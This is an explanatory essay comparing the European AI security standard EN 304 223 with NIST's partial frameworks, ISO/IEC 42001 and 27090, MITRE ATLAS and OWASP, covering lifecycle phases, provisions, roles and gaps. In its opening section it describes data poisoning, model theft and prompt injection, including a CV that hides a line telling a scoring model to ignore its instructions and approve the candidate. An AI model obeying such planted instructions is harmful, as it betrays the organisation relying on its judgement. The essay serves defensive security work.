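# One security standard for AI systems or several partial frameworks

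## What has to be secured and what kinds of document say how

AI security is the protection of an AI system, its data and its model from attack. It is a branch of cybersecurity, distinct from AI safety, which deals with harm that the system itself may do. Anyone who builds or runs an AI system has to decide what to protect and how well, and often has to show the result to a customer or regulator. An organisation can follow a single standard, one document meant to suffice as its security baseline (the minimum it must meet) from the system's design to its retirement. The main example is EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from ETSI, one of Europe's official standards bodies. Alternatively, the organisation can assemble its rules from partial frameworks, documents that each cover some stages or risks and rely on others for the rest, such as the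 guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

### What can go wrong, and when

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the instructions, and a security hole is usually in a piece of code that someone can find and patch. A machine-learning model gets its behaviour from data. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs are right, and no single line of code explains why the model takes one picture for a stop sign and another for a speed limit. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's reference work on attacks against AI, trace a class of attacks to this statistical way of working. Attackers can change a model's behaviour by tampering with its data, and they may learn things its owner meant to keep private by querying it.

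Where an attacker can get into an AI system depends on which phase of its life the system is in. ETSI defines five phases: design, development (which includes training), deployment, maintenance and end of life. A system that takes real inputs is in deployment or maintenance, which Vassilev and colleagues treat as one deployment stage.

Data poisoning mostly happens during development. An attacker adds malicious examples to the training data so that the model learns something its developer never intended. For instance, some public datasets are only lists of web addresses, and an attacker who buys one of the domains can replace its content before the next developer downloads it. Systems that keep learning in use remain exposed after development. In 2016, users poisoned Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which updated itself from conversations on Twitter, and Microsoft took it down less than a day after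 its launch.

Attackers use adversarial inputs once the system is running. They alter the input rather than the model, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the output is wrong. The misread stop sign is a real example.

Prompt injection is also an attack on a running system, here one built on a language model. The attacker plants instructions in text that the model will process, and the model follows them instead of the developer's. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve them for interview.

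Model theft means taking the model itself or obtaining a copy that works about as well. A thief can steal the stored weights at any time from training onwards, or send a running model many queries and rebuild it from the answers. Extraction of training data also relies on queries, but the attacker uses them to make the model reproduce or reveal records from its training set. That risk arises mainly while the system runs, but a copy left on a server after retirement still holds the same information. ETSI devotes a separate principle to disposing of data and models at end of life.

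David C thinks it is dangerous to compare prompt injection to SQL injection, as security people tend to do. SQL injection is a nearly thirty-year-old attack on databases in which the attacker types a command into a field meant for data, such as a box on a web page. Developers stop it with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never runs the contents of the field as a command. A language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all of it, so there is no place to put such a barrier. David C therefore recommends limiting the damage by not giving a model that reads email from strangers any tool that a stranger should not be able to use.

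*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026) has since proved more generally that, for any finite set of guardrails (the rules that restrict what a model will output), some prompt exists that gets round them. The proof doesn't show how to find that prompt. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) reports that the practical response is to keep looking for new attacks, keep updating and plan for recovery, until breaking in takes more resources than attackers will commit. A standard therefore can't sensibly require complete protection from hostile prompts, but it can require an organisation to make attacks harder and to contain the ones that succeed.

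Ordinary security still matters a great deal because AI systems are software, with the usual servers, passwords and third-party libraries. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on those to the traditional cybersecurity literature. McKinney and Python (2026) wrote *EFF’s AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* for the digital-rights group EFF after a run of news stories about AI breaching websites. They argue that the problem may feel new, but good practice for handling it has long existed. Their argument is about AI as the intruder, so it applies only partly to AI as the target.

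### Six kinds of document

An organisation that goes looking for instructions will find documents that differ less in topic than in what they can make anyone do.

| Kind | Example | What it contains | What it can oblige an organisation to do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | EU AI Act | Legal duties, heaviest for high-risk systems | Comply, if the organisation falls within its scope | Bind anyone outside that scope |
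| Management-system standard | ISO/IEC 42001 | Rules for how an organisation runs its AI work: policies, roles, reviews | Run and document the process, if it wants the certificate | Fix a level of security for a particular system |
| Technical standard | EN 304 223 | Numbered provisions about the system, with "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations | Meet the "shall" provisions, if it claims to conform | Make anyone claim to conform |
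| Voluntary framework | NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Activities and desired outcomes | Nothing | Provide a pass mark |
| Control catalogue | NIST SP 800-53 | Specific safeguards to choose from | Nothing by itself; US federal agencies must use this one under separate rules | Decide which safeguards a given company needs |
| Threat list | MITRE ATLAS; OWASP Top 10 for language-model applications | Known attacks and weaknesses | Nothing | Show that a system is secure |

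Only the law binds anyone directly. The other documents gain force when a law, contract or customer refers to them, or when an organisation claims to conform to them. NIST's attack reference, for example, states that its guidance is voluntary and creates neither a legal requirement nor a legal defence, so a company that suffered a breach could not defend itself in law merely by showing that it had followed the document.

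*A blueprint has to choose* (Saxton, 2026), a consultant's note on sorting these documents, reports that UKAS, Britain's accreditation body, granted BSI the first accreditation to certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001 in January 2026. A certificate confirms that a company has a proper process for managing its AI, but the company may still run a recruitment tool that follows instructions hidden in a CV.

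The kinds of document complement one another, at least in principle. According to *LAAF* (2026), a review of accountability for language-model applications, the AI Act is binding, the NIST framework provides operational detail, ISO/IEC 42001 allows conformity to be certified, and sector guidance fits a particular field, but no single instrument does all four. *STRIDE-AI* (2026), which proposes a method for assessing the security of generative AI, instead describes the NIST framework as intentionally non-prescriptive. Both descriptions seem fair, because the framework goes into some detail about what to consider but leaves the choice of safeguards to the reader.

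### One standard for the world, one document for an organisation

In SC Media's *Why existing AI security standards fall short*, Elad Schulman argues for a universal AI security standard. Payment processing has a dedicated security standard, PCI DSS, and he finds nothing comparable for AI. He says that existing documents define AI differently and are mostly voluntary, while the EU AI Act applies only to companies based or operating in its jurisdiction. As a result, he argues, businesses struggle to tell whether they meet their legal duties, and after a breach they cannot claim to have followed best practice because there is no agreed version of it. His proposed standard would have concrete controls (specific safeguards that an auditor can check), independent certification, and enough flexibility for local law and firms of every size. He sees inertia as the main obstacle. The existing documents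 he lists include laws, management systems and company guidelines, but not EN 304 223.

The software company Red Hat takes the opposite view, stating that "No single framework addresses the full scope of AI security and safety." Its specialists tell enterprises to use ATLAS for attack techniques, NIST for risk management, OWASP for developers' checklists and the ISO/IEC standards for governance. *STRIDE-AI* gives this view some support, noting that ATLAS has no procedure for carrying out an assessment, the OWASP list has no method for the whole lifecycle, and Google's security framework, SAIF, relies on Google's own infrastructure. But Red Hat's claim is easier to defend because it covers safety as well as security, and a document could cover security well while leaving safety out altogether.

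The companies in this argument have a commercial interest in it. Schulman runs Lasso Security, an AI security vendor, and a standard with compulsory audits would send customers to firms like his. Red Hat's article closes by inviting readers to talk to its AI consultants, who get more work when there are more frameworks to combine. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes guidance as fragmented and offers Cisco's own framework as the solution, with a comparison table in which only Cisco's has a "Yes" for all three of content safety, AI security and lifecycle scope. Academics have a milder version of the same incentive, since a paper that finds a gap usually proposes its own framework to fill it. These interests are a reason to want evidence from people with less at stake, though they do not make anyone wrong.

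Schulman and Red Hat are also partly answering different questions. Governments and standards bodies decide whether the world should have one AI security standard, while an organisation's own management decides whether it should work from one document. The answers can differ. A hospital could adopt EN 304 223 as its only AI security baseline while dozens of rival texts stayed in circulation, and a bank would still have to follow banking rules even if the world agreed on a universal AI standard. Schulman moves between the two questions without saying so, objecting both to differences between jurisdictions and to groups inside one company pursuing separate strategies.

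*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) describes that second problem in more detail. The security team pursues ISO/IEC 42001 as an extension of its existing information-security certificate, the engineers adopt the NIST framework, and the lawyers read the AI Act on their own. The company ends up with separate inventories of its AI systems and separate risk registers. It could fix this without waiting for a world standard by keeping one inventory and one register and noting which document each entry addresses. Saxton similarly starts a client's plan by deciding what each published document will and won't be used for.

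### Six tests

Security rules for AI systems, whether in one standard or several frameworks, need to cover every stage of the lifecycle and every type of attack. In *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems*, Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues (2026) compared twelve earlier models and frameworks and found only two that extend to retirement, ETSI's EN 304 223 and one from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. Their own model is more detailed than ETSI's, with 32 stages instead of five phases. For example, it separates training on sample answers from training on human preferences because different people could sabotage each. They also found that the AI Act, the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 call for most of their evidence around deployment, although developers make the most consequential choices, such as what data to use, much earlier. Because their model is an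 analysis of documents, it can show where rules are thin but not how often attackers exploit those gaps.

Speed and durability can conflict. Speed is how quickly the people who write the rules can respond to a new kind of attack. EN 304 223 dates from December 2025 but cites the 2023 edition of NIST's attack reference, which NIST had updated in March 2025. In November 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition, centred on AI agents, which take actions through software tools as well as answering in text. NIST labels it an "SI" report, for Super Intelligence, the US government's new term for AI. Durability is whether a rule still makes sense after the technology changes. Vassilev's proof suggests that a fixed list of forbidden prompts will always be incomplete, while a duty to keep testing and updating might last for years.

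Fit is whether the same wording works for a hospital, a bank and a company of ten people. Proof covers whether an outsider can check that an organisation follows the rules, and whether organisations that follow them suffer fewer or less damaging attacks. An auditor can establish the first without establishing the second. Cost includes the safeguards, the audits, and the hours staff spend repeatedly describing the same system for different readers.

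## How a single lifecycle standard works: the European standard EN 304 223

ETSI's standard EN 304 223 is meant to cover the whole life of an AI system. It is sixteen pages long, and the rules take up about six of them. They apply to any AI system intended for deployment, including generative AI, but not to systems that academics build purely for research. The standard derives from the UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), and one of its definitions still refers to "the voluntary Code". The UK government published an earlier draft of that code in May 2024 in *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*. The draft was based on guidelines that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had written with the US cybersecurity agency CISA and other partners.

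### Five phases and 72 provisions

In the first phase, secure design, organisations must add AI security to staff training and tailor it to each person's job (principle 1). Before creating a system, they must document the problem it is meant to solve and the security risks it brings (principle 2). ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a companion report with worked examples, suggests that a company wanting only simple summaries should consider a task-specific algorithm at this stage, because a large language model carries more risk.

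Under Principle 3, developers and operators must analyse how someone might attack the system. ETSI recommends that they include attacks specific to AI, such as data poisoning and membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data. Developers must also manage the risk from unneeded functions. For example, a model that accepts images when the product only uses text gives an attacker one more way in. Principle 4, on human responsibility, consists mostly of recommendations.

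Principles 5 to 9 deal with secure development and cover asset inventory, infrastructure, the supply chain, documentation and testing. Some of the requirements are quite specific to AI. Developers must release cryptographic hashes (digital fingerprints) of model components so that recipients can check that the files haven't been altered. They must also document where public training data came from, and ETSI recommends recording the web address and time of download. A developer who later learns that a web page was poisoned could then check whether and when they had copied it.

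Principle 10, the only one for deployment, mainly covers what operators tell users about how the system will use their data, its limits and the updates that affect their security. Principles 11 and 12 cover updates and monitoring during maintenance, and principle 13 covers disposing of data and models at the end of the system's life.

| Phase | Principles | Provisions | With a "shall" | With "should" only |
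|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1–4 | 26 | 18 | 8 |
| Development | 5–9 | 31 | 22 | 9 |
| Deployment | 10 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Maintenance | 11–12 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| End of life | 13 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 13 | 72 | 49 | 23 |

Four of the 49 provisions with a "shall" also contain a "should". For example, developers and operators must analyse threats, but the list of attacks to consider is a recommendation.

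Design and development hold 57 of the 72 provisions. Batzolis and colleagues found that other documents cover these early stages less thoroughly. The headings slightly overstate the early focus, because some rules filed under development apply to running systems, such as those on incident plans and on limiting how fast outsiders can query a model. The standard is least strict on maintenance, where only three of the eight provisions contain a requirement, compared with about two-thirds across the whole document, even though prompt injection and adversarial inputs both target systems in use.

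### Who has to do what

ETSI assigns most duties to three roles. A developer creates or adapts a model or system. A system operator builds it into an organisation's infrastructure or keeps it running. A data custodian controls who may use the data and protects its integrity. One organisation can hold several roles, so a hospital that adapts another company's model and runs it on its own servers is both a developer and a system operator.

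Every principle except the tenth opens with a line naming the roles it mainly applies to. Developers appear in all twelve of these lines, operators in eleven and data custodians in three. An organisation can't divide the work from these lines alone. The line for the supply chain principle includes custodians, but none of its provisions gives them a task. Principle 2 doesn't list them, although one of its provisions requires them to ensure that a system's intended use suits the sensitivity of its training data. Users must also help protect sensitive data against unauthorised access.

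The roles matter most when a company buys its model from someone else. Suppose a shop builds a chatbot on a large provider's model. A provider that follows the standard must tell the shop about threats it cannot resolve, and the shop must then warn its customers. But a provider that does not claim to follow the standard has no obligations to the shop under it. The standard requires the shop to carry out due diligence on the provider, but only recommends making sure that the provider follows the standard. ETSI's guide tells the shop to ask for evidence, but a small customer may not get it.

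### Permissions, models and environments

When an AI system interacts with other systems or data sources, provision 5.1.2-6 requires developers and operators to give it only the permissions it needs to function and to assess the risk of those permissions. Security engineers call this least privilege, and here it applies to a program whose behaviour nobody can fully predict. An engineer can start by listing every connected system and removing write access where read access is enough. ETSI's guide suggests asking what would happen if the AI system used its connections in the wrong order or for an unintended purpose. It also suggests showing the list to a security specialist and asking what harm they could do with the same permissions.

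Deciding which powers are necessary is a matter of judgement. The recruiter's CV-scoring system needs to read a CV and record a score. If the company decides that its product should also send interview invitations, the power to send them becomes necessary for the product to function, and the company can grant it after a risk assessment. ETSI sets no level of risk above which a person has to approve an action. In its 2024 draft, the UK government was somewhat more specific, telling organisations to restrict the identities under which an AI system acts and to add outside fail-safes if necessary. Neither point is in the final provision.

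Provision 5.2.2-1 requires developers and operators to evaluate their access controls and identify "appropriate measures" to secure models, data, the pipelines that process them and the APIs through which other programs use them. An engineer can find out today who can change each model or start a training run. ETSI's guide recommends access by role. In its fraud-detection example, data scientists can reach the training data, machine-learning engineers can tune the model, and neither group has more access than its work requires.

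The organisation decides which measures are appropriate and, read literally, this provision only requires it to identify them, not to put them in place. The UK government's draft had the stronger wording "shall adopt appropriate access controls". Other provisions close most of the gap. Organisations must have tools to authenticate and secure their AI assets (5.2.1-2), protect sensitive data against unauthorised access (5.2.1-4), and put "proportionate protections" around confidential model weights (5.2.1-4.2). If a company identified appropriate controls but left its model weights open to every employee, an auditor would have to rely on those other provisions to fail the company.

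Provision 5.2.2-3, the most concrete of the three access rules, says developers must create dedicated environments for development and tuning, with technical controls that keep them separate. Non-public training data may exist only in the training and development environments. An engineer can set up separate accounts and networks, then block the live system from reading the stored training data. ETSI's guide describes a cheaper version for small teams that uses containers (isolated packages of software) and scripts that move approved models into production.

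The rule about private training data is hard to apply to some ordinary systems. A fraud model learns from past transactions, which may also be stored in a live database for other reasons. Read literally, the rule would forbid this. Presumably only the copy prepared for training has to stay out of production, but organisations must work that out for themselves. In ETSI's fraud-detection example, the model later learns continuously in use, so the boundary between training and production is no longer clear.

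### Logs, updates and disposal

Principle 12 requires only that operators log system and user actions to support security compliance, investigations and the repair of vulnerabilities (5.4.2-1). ETSI recommends that they also analyse the logs, monitor the model's internal states where this would help, and watch for changes in performance. An operator could therefore meet the requirement without ever looking at the logs.

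Choosing what to log is harder than switching logging on. For a chatbot, ETSI's guide suggests recording times, session numbers and response times. It advises against keeping full prompts unless the company anonymises them or needs them to solve a problem. That protects users' privacy, but the logs might show when something odd happened without showing the injected instruction that caused it. The standard sets no retention period. In the guide's examples, the retention period is six months or a year for most logs and "X years" for fraud records.

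The recommendations are easy to set aside. For example, provision 5.4.2-4 recommends tracking changes in a system's behaviour over time, but the chatbot company in ETSI's guide takes no action on it because the company does not train on users' prompts. The chatbot runs on another company's model, however, which can change even if the chatbot company trains nothing. Elsewhere in the guide, the same company tracks how often a conversation needs a human, which would catch some of these changes.

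Developers must provide security patches "where possible" and notify operators, who must pass them on to users (5.4.1-1). If no update is possible, developers need a contingency plan (5.4.1-1.1). An engineer can automate most of this for ordinary software components. The chatbot company in ETSI's guide patches its packages weekly, though the standard sets no deadline. A weakness in what a model has learned may have no patch in the usual sense, in which case the developer has to choose between retraining the model and putting a filter around it.

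ETSI also recommends treating a major update as a new model and testing it again, but does not define "major". Principle 9 may already impose a stricter duty, because it says developers must ensure that every model they release has gone through security testing. The organisation also has to decide whether an update counts as a release.

Anyone who retires a system must involve the data custodians and "securely delete applicable data and configuration details" (5.5.1-2). An engineer can prepare by listing every copy and backup, and ETSI's guide cites NIST's guidelines on wiping storage media. It is hard to tell which data is "applicable". In the guide's fraud-detection example, the company deletes all historical transaction data on retirement, but under the logging rules it keeps transaction logs for as long as financial regulations require. The provision also doesn't mention the model, although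 the principle's title does and the company in the guide's example deletes the weights.

The rule on transfers (5.5.1-1) is odder. A company that transfers or shares ownership of a model or its training data must "securely dispose of these assets", but one that shares a model usually wants to keep using it. ETSI's guide more sensibly recommends procedures for either transferring the assets securely or deleting them.

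### Why so much is left open

Much of the looseness was deliberate. The UK government consulted on its draft from May to August 2024 and received 123 responses, about two-thirds of them from organisations. According to its *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025), 80% of the 116 who answered the main question backed a voluntary code leading to a global standard, 11% opposed the plan and 9% did not know. Some opponents thought a new standard unnecessary, and others wanted the government to make security requirements compulsory straight away.

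Respondents were much more divided on the level of detail. Of the 107 who answered, 45% thought the draft had enough detail to improve security, 32% thought it did not, and 23% did not know. The UK government describes the 45% as a majority, though it is less than half. Among those who answered yes and gave further comments, the most common request was still for more detail, including sub-provisions and guidance on implementation.

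The government declined to add the sub-provisions, saying that the existing level of detail had support and that it did not want to make the code prescriptive. Instead, it commissioned the technology company Kainos to write an implementation guide. The finished standard still has 21 second-level provisions, so the government had rejected a further layer of detail, not sub-provisions altogether.

Individual rules changed for the same reason. The draft required organisations to review the content of their AI security training at least every six months. The UK government removed fixed intervals like this, and the wording is now "regularly", which, according to ETSI's guide, can mean anything from continuously to once a year, depending on the risk. The government also cut back the rules on testing after some respondents called them too prescriptive and pointed out that there was no agreed international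 framework for red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The standard requires security testing but only recommends independent testers.

Some changes strengthened the text. Respondents asked for rules on the end of an AI system's life, and the government added principle 13. It also turned the recommendation on cryptographic hashes into a requirement.

There is a reasonable case for the general approach, since a six-monthly review would be too slow after a serious new attack and might achieve little in a quiet year. But without a number in the text, two companies can do very different amounts of work and both claim to conform, so a customer comparing them has to look at what each one does.

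### Whether the standard is enough on its own

ETSI's *A world first* (2026) calls EN 304 223 the first global standard to set minimum security requirements across the whole AI lifecycle for everyone in the supply chain. The standard's five phases support the claim about breadth, but that breadth doesn't necessarily mean an organisation could work from this document alone.

Formally, an organisation could use EN 304 223 on its own. The standard has no normative references, which are other documents that an organisation must apply to conform. Its 25 informative references are optional reading and include NIST's risk framework, NIST's reference work on attacks, MITRE's ATLAS, and material from Google, Cisco and Amazon. Another, OWASP's AI Exchange, is a collection of threats and safeguards that appears under ten of the standard's thirteen principles.

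An engineer with only the standard's sixteen pages would soon need help, most obviously from ETSI's companion guide. The guide gives examples for all 72 provisions in four settings: a chatbot built on another company's model, a fraud-detection system, a large model provider, and a small organisation with a language model that anyone can download. The examples are optional, and some are unfinished. For instance, the suggested limit on queries to a model is "X requests per minute per user". The guide doesn't explain how to check conformity, which another ETSI document, TS 104 216, covers.

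The guide has 151 references. ETSI refers readers to OWASP, MITRE and NIST for complete lists of attacks, and the chatbot company in the guide's example also implements NIST's risk framework. A reader who set out to follow one standard can therefore end up with much the same documents that Red Hat recommends. But EN 304 223 sets the duties the organisation has to meet, so the other documents only help it meet them, and it doesn't have to reconcile several sets of requirements.

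ETSI also assumes that ordinary security is already in place. The provisions refer to an existing training programme, "broader software security practices" and secure supply-chain processes without setting them out. The UK government said in 2024 that it expected organisations using the AI code to follow its separate codes on software and cyber governance too. EN 304 223 is therefore better understood as a complete baseline for AI-specific security, to be added to a general security baseline.

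Conforming to EN 304 223 does not by itself satisfy an organisation's legal duties, as ETSI's guide makes clear. The standard's entry in the Estonian catalogue lists no EU directive or regulation that it supports. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Agentic AI and cybersecurity* (2026) concludes that no single international standard covers all the EU legal requirements that apply to AI agents.

The most obvious gap in EN 304 223 is its treatment of agents. The standard never uses the words "agent" or "agentic". It defines an AI system by outputs such as content, forecasts, recommendations and decisions, and mentions actions only in a note to a different definition. The introduction lists indirect prompt injection, such as the line hidden in a CV, as a risk, but no provision mentions it by name.

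EN 304 223 covers agents because they are AI systems that interact with other systems. Its rule on permissions matters most for them, and in discussing that rule, ETSI's guide warns that an attacker can coerce the actions of "agentic systems". The rules on external components, logging and recovery also apply. But the standard does not cover how one agent should treat instructions from another, or which actions need a person's approval. It recommends building in human oversight, but imposes duties related to oversight only where an organisation relies on it to control a risk (5.1.4-3). A company could therefore run an unsupervised agent and still conform, provided it had assessed the risk and met the other requirements.

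ETSI nevertheless presents the standard as a starting point for agents. The programme of its October 2026 security conference included a talk by the consultant Scott Cadzow, *EN 304 223* (ETSI, 2026), subtitled "setting the baseline for addressing agentic AI". A companion document on generative AI, TR 104 159, is also forthcoming, according to arc42's *ETSI EN 304 223*, an entry in an online guide to software quality.

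One requirement, by contrast, is too strong. Developers and operators must ensure that their systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks" (5.1.2-2), but Vassilev's proof shows that guardrails cannot guarantee this. ETSI accepts elsewhere in the standard that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems whatever controls an organisation applies. In its guide, ETSI interprets the requirement as defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection and a plan for when they fail. Organisations can honestly claim conformity only under this weaker interpretation.

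During the 2024 consultation, techUK, the trade association for Britain's technology industry, raised a more basic objection. Most of the members who contributed to its response saw no need for a new national code (techUK, 2024). The association wanted the government to encourage companies to apply existing standards to AI first, and then to identify where AI needed something more. It also warned that using the AI code alongside the separate code for software vendors would take significant effort. This objection qualifies the 80% support because the government counted responses, so a trade association speaking for many companies may have counted the same as one individual.

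Turning the code into a European standard resolves the complaint that it was national, but not the one that existing standards should come first. The UK government argues that AI needs its own code because it differs from other software in its risks, such as data poisoning, and in how organisations manage data. The finished text gives each side some support. An annex to ETSI's guide describes the principle on updates as "not specific to AI", and a well-run company will already have an incident plan, a policy for reporting vulnerabilities and logs. It is much less likely to have recorded the origin of scraped training data or considered the risk from a model's unused ability to read images. techUK's members could fairly reply that they had these gaps in mind, and that a much shorter document would have filled them.

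## How several partial frameworks divide the work

NIST works in roughly the way techUK wanted, by adding to existing documents. It is writing AI supplements to its general cybersecurity framework, its catalogue of safeguards and its guide to developing secure software. The writers use NIST's reference work on attacks to identify threats. International standards bodies, volunteers and companies have also written documents that overlap with NIST's.

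### Ranking outcomes: the Cyber AI Profile

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 (CSF) lists 106 outcomes that an organisation might want from its security work, under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. One outcome is that the organisation understands which services it depends on and has told the people concerned. The organisation decides how to achieve each outcome. A profile ranks the outcomes for one technology or sector. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) rank them for AI in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (IR 8596), a preliminary draft that they warn may change significantly.

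NIST's Cyber AI Profile ranks every outcome three times, once for each of three aims. Secure means protecting AI systems, along with the data and suppliers they rely on. Defend means using AI in an organisation's security work, for instance to sort real threats from false alarms. Thwart means preparing for attackers who use AI, for example to write convincing phishing emails. Only Secure is AI security in the strict sense, although the advice under Defend includes protecting the AI tools that a security team relies on.

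The ranks are 1 (high priority), 2 (moderate) and 3 (foundational), though foundational does not mean low priority. An outcome can have a higher priority for one aim than for another. Knowing which services the organisation depends on has rank 1 under Secure, because staff need to know which parts of the business rely on an AI system, but rank 3 under Thwart. Understanding legal and contractual duties has rank 3 under Secure but rank 1 under Defend, where Megas and colleagues suggest using AI to summarise the rules and check compliance.

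Where AI changes nothing, the entry reads "Standard cybersecurity practices apply." Under Secure, this is the only advice for four of the first eight outcomes, though three of the four also include a general remark about AI. This partly supports techUK's view, since an organisation that already has good security has less to add than the document's length of about a hundred pages suggests.

To use the profile, an organisation needs a working cybersecurity programme. It compares its current practice with the profile's ranked outcomes to produce an ordered list of improvements. It can start with only the high priorities, or drop one of the three aims. The profile applies to almost every organisation, since it is meant for any that builds, buys or uses AI, or that wants to prepare for attackers who use it.

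The ranks are debatable. Megas and colleagues call the ranking a subjective exercise, based on observation in the field and expert opinion, although NIST held workshops and three working sessions. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that NIST's community of interest had more than 6,500 contributors.

### Choosing safeguards: the control overlays

An engineer who knows the desired outcome still has to find the safeguards, or controls, that produce it. NIST's catalogue of controls, SP 800-53, covers information systems in general, and an overlay adapts it to one kind of system. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, this can involve selecting controls, modifying them, adding guidance and filling in values that the catalogue leaves blank, such as how often to scan for weaknesses.

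NIST is preparing control overlays for five uses of AI: generative AI such as chatbots, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and the development of AI itself. It renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS in October 2026, and the project's page is now titled *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. The latest overlay text listed there is an outline for predictive AI, which NIST (2026) issued in January for discussion at a workshop.

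According to the outline, NIST builds an overlay by taking the attacks in AI 100-2, the reference work by Vassilev and colleagues, and looking for SP 800-53 controls that would counter them. It then marks the controls that an organisation should already have because they belong to NIST's "moderate" baseline, which is meant for systems where a breach would do serious but not catastrophic harm. Finally, it tailors the controls to particular uses. For predictive AI, NIST has chosen forecasting when machinery will need maintenance and screening job applicants' CVs.

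Least privilege, control AC-06, is one of the worked examples. NIST leaves the catalogue control unchanged and explains how it applies to AI. The organisation identifies the minimum access that each user, service, model and data pipeline needs. NIST suggests giving training pipelines, live services and monitoring agents separate identities, and restricting each service account to particular datasets, models and computing resources. The entry ends with the identifiers of the attacks that the control addresses, so a reader can look up why it is there. ETSI's provision on permissions has much the same aim, but an engineer would need ETSI's companion guide to get this much help. NIST's text is more specific than ETSI's provision but no stricter, because it only asks organisations to consider the separate identities.

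NIST works through eleven controls in the outline, six of them outside the moderate baseline. It adds AI-specific explanation to all eleven and sets a value in one (when to scan for vulnerabilities), but it doesn't change the requirements themselves. It lists another 48 controls that it might include, from input validation to automatic voltage regulation. So for predictive AI, at least, NIST mostly reinterprets and extends familiar safeguards. Predictive systems are the closest to ordinary software, so the overlays for chatbots and agents may need more. NIST has asked reviewers whether it should add controls that the catalogue lacks.

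Overlays suit organisations that already work with SP 800-53, especially US federal agencies. These organisations have the staff and procedures to implement and assess controls, and an overlay gives them a list of additions. A small company that has not implemented the moderate baseline would find gaps in the list, because NIST may include an enhancement (an extra requirement attached to a control) without the control itself. NIST says it will revisit its assumption that the baseline is in place.

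### Building models and naming attacks

Another NIST document, SP 800-218A, is for model developers. It is a profile of the agency's Secure Software Development Framework, and it covers generative AI and "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that someone could also put to dangerous use. For developers who already have a development process, it lists the parts of a model that matter most for security, with good practices for protecting them. A company that buys a finished model could use the same list to question its supplier.

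NIST's planned overlay for developers will match SP 800-53 controls to the practices in SP 800-218A. It will also draw on AI 800-1, a draft on managing the risk that people misuse powerful models. Misuse is largely a matter of AI safety, so developers will have to work out whether each resulting control protects the model or protects the public from it.

Vassilev and colleagues' AI 100-2 classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the lifecycle, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. It gives each attack an agreed name and number, and describes known ways to reduce the damage. It has no controls to implement, but security testers can use it to plan tests, and standards writers can use it to check their drafts for gaps.

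The draft of the taxonomy's next edition, now numbered SP 2400-102, adds an index of attacks on agents, and NIST is taking comments until 18 December 2026. NIST says the taxonomy is for everyone who designs, develops, deploys, evaluates or governs AI systems, and is also meant to inform other standards and future practice guides. The second purpose is probably more important, because few companies would use a taxonomy to run their security, whereas the overlays depend on it directly.

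### Documents from outside NIST

| Document | What the reader gets | Layer | Lifecycle stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Certifiable rules for managing AI, including risk assessment, records and oversight of suppliers | The organisation | All, through management processes |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Advice on the consequences, detection and mitigation of at least a dozen attacks | Data, models and applications | All |
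| OWASP Top 10 lists (one for language-model applications, one for agents) | The ten most prominent risks in each field | Mainly applications | Mostly deployment and maintenance |
| MITRE ATLAS | Attackers' tactics and techniques, with mitigations | Data, models and the pipelines around them | Development and use, arranged by the attacker's steps; no retirement stage |
| Google's SAIF | Fifteen risks linked to parts of a system, with separate roles for those who create models and those who use them | Data, infrastructure, models and applications | Development and use; no retirement stage |

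ISO/IEC (2026) published the newest of these, ISO/IEC 27090, on 14 October 2026. It covers threats throughout the lifecycle and applies to organisations of every type and size. ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, a consultancy's guide to the standard, reports that it gives each threat about a page and has an annex matching attacks to lifecycle stages and to the assets they affect. This makes it the closest ISO document to EN 304 223 in breadth, but it offers guidance while EN 304 223 sets requirements, so a customer cannot ask a supplier to conform to it in the same way. ISO27001security also notes that the standard concentrates on deliberate attacks by capable outsiders and largely leaves out accidents and insiders. Batzolis and colleagues count insiders as one of four classes of attacker, since people who label training data or rate a model's answers are well placed to corrupt the model.

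ATLAS and the OWASP lists are easier to start using because each does one small job. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* says that the OWASP lists turn scattered research into categories that a team can test, but give little detail on how attacks unfold. Cisco also points out that ATLAS relies on documented attacks and so offers little on attacks that people can foresee but have not yet seen. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls ATLAS a "thin catalogue" beside ATT&CK, MITRE's older collection of attacks on ordinary computer systems. It is thin partly because it sticks to evidence. ATLAS does contain numbered mitigations, several of which Megas and colleagues cite in the profile, so Cisco is a little unfair to say that it does not prescribe controls, although it doesn't oblige anyone to adopt them.

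### Attempts to measure the gaps

Cisco compares its framework with four alternatives (ATLAS, NIST's attack taxonomy, OWASP and a group of company guidelines) in a table that rates each one "Yes", "Partial" or "No" on seven dimensions. Cisco's framework gets "Yes" on all seven. Of the 28 ratings for the alternatives, 3 are "Yes", 17 are "Partial" and 8 are "No". Cisco explains the ratings in a commentary on each alternative but gives no scoring rule that another team could apply.

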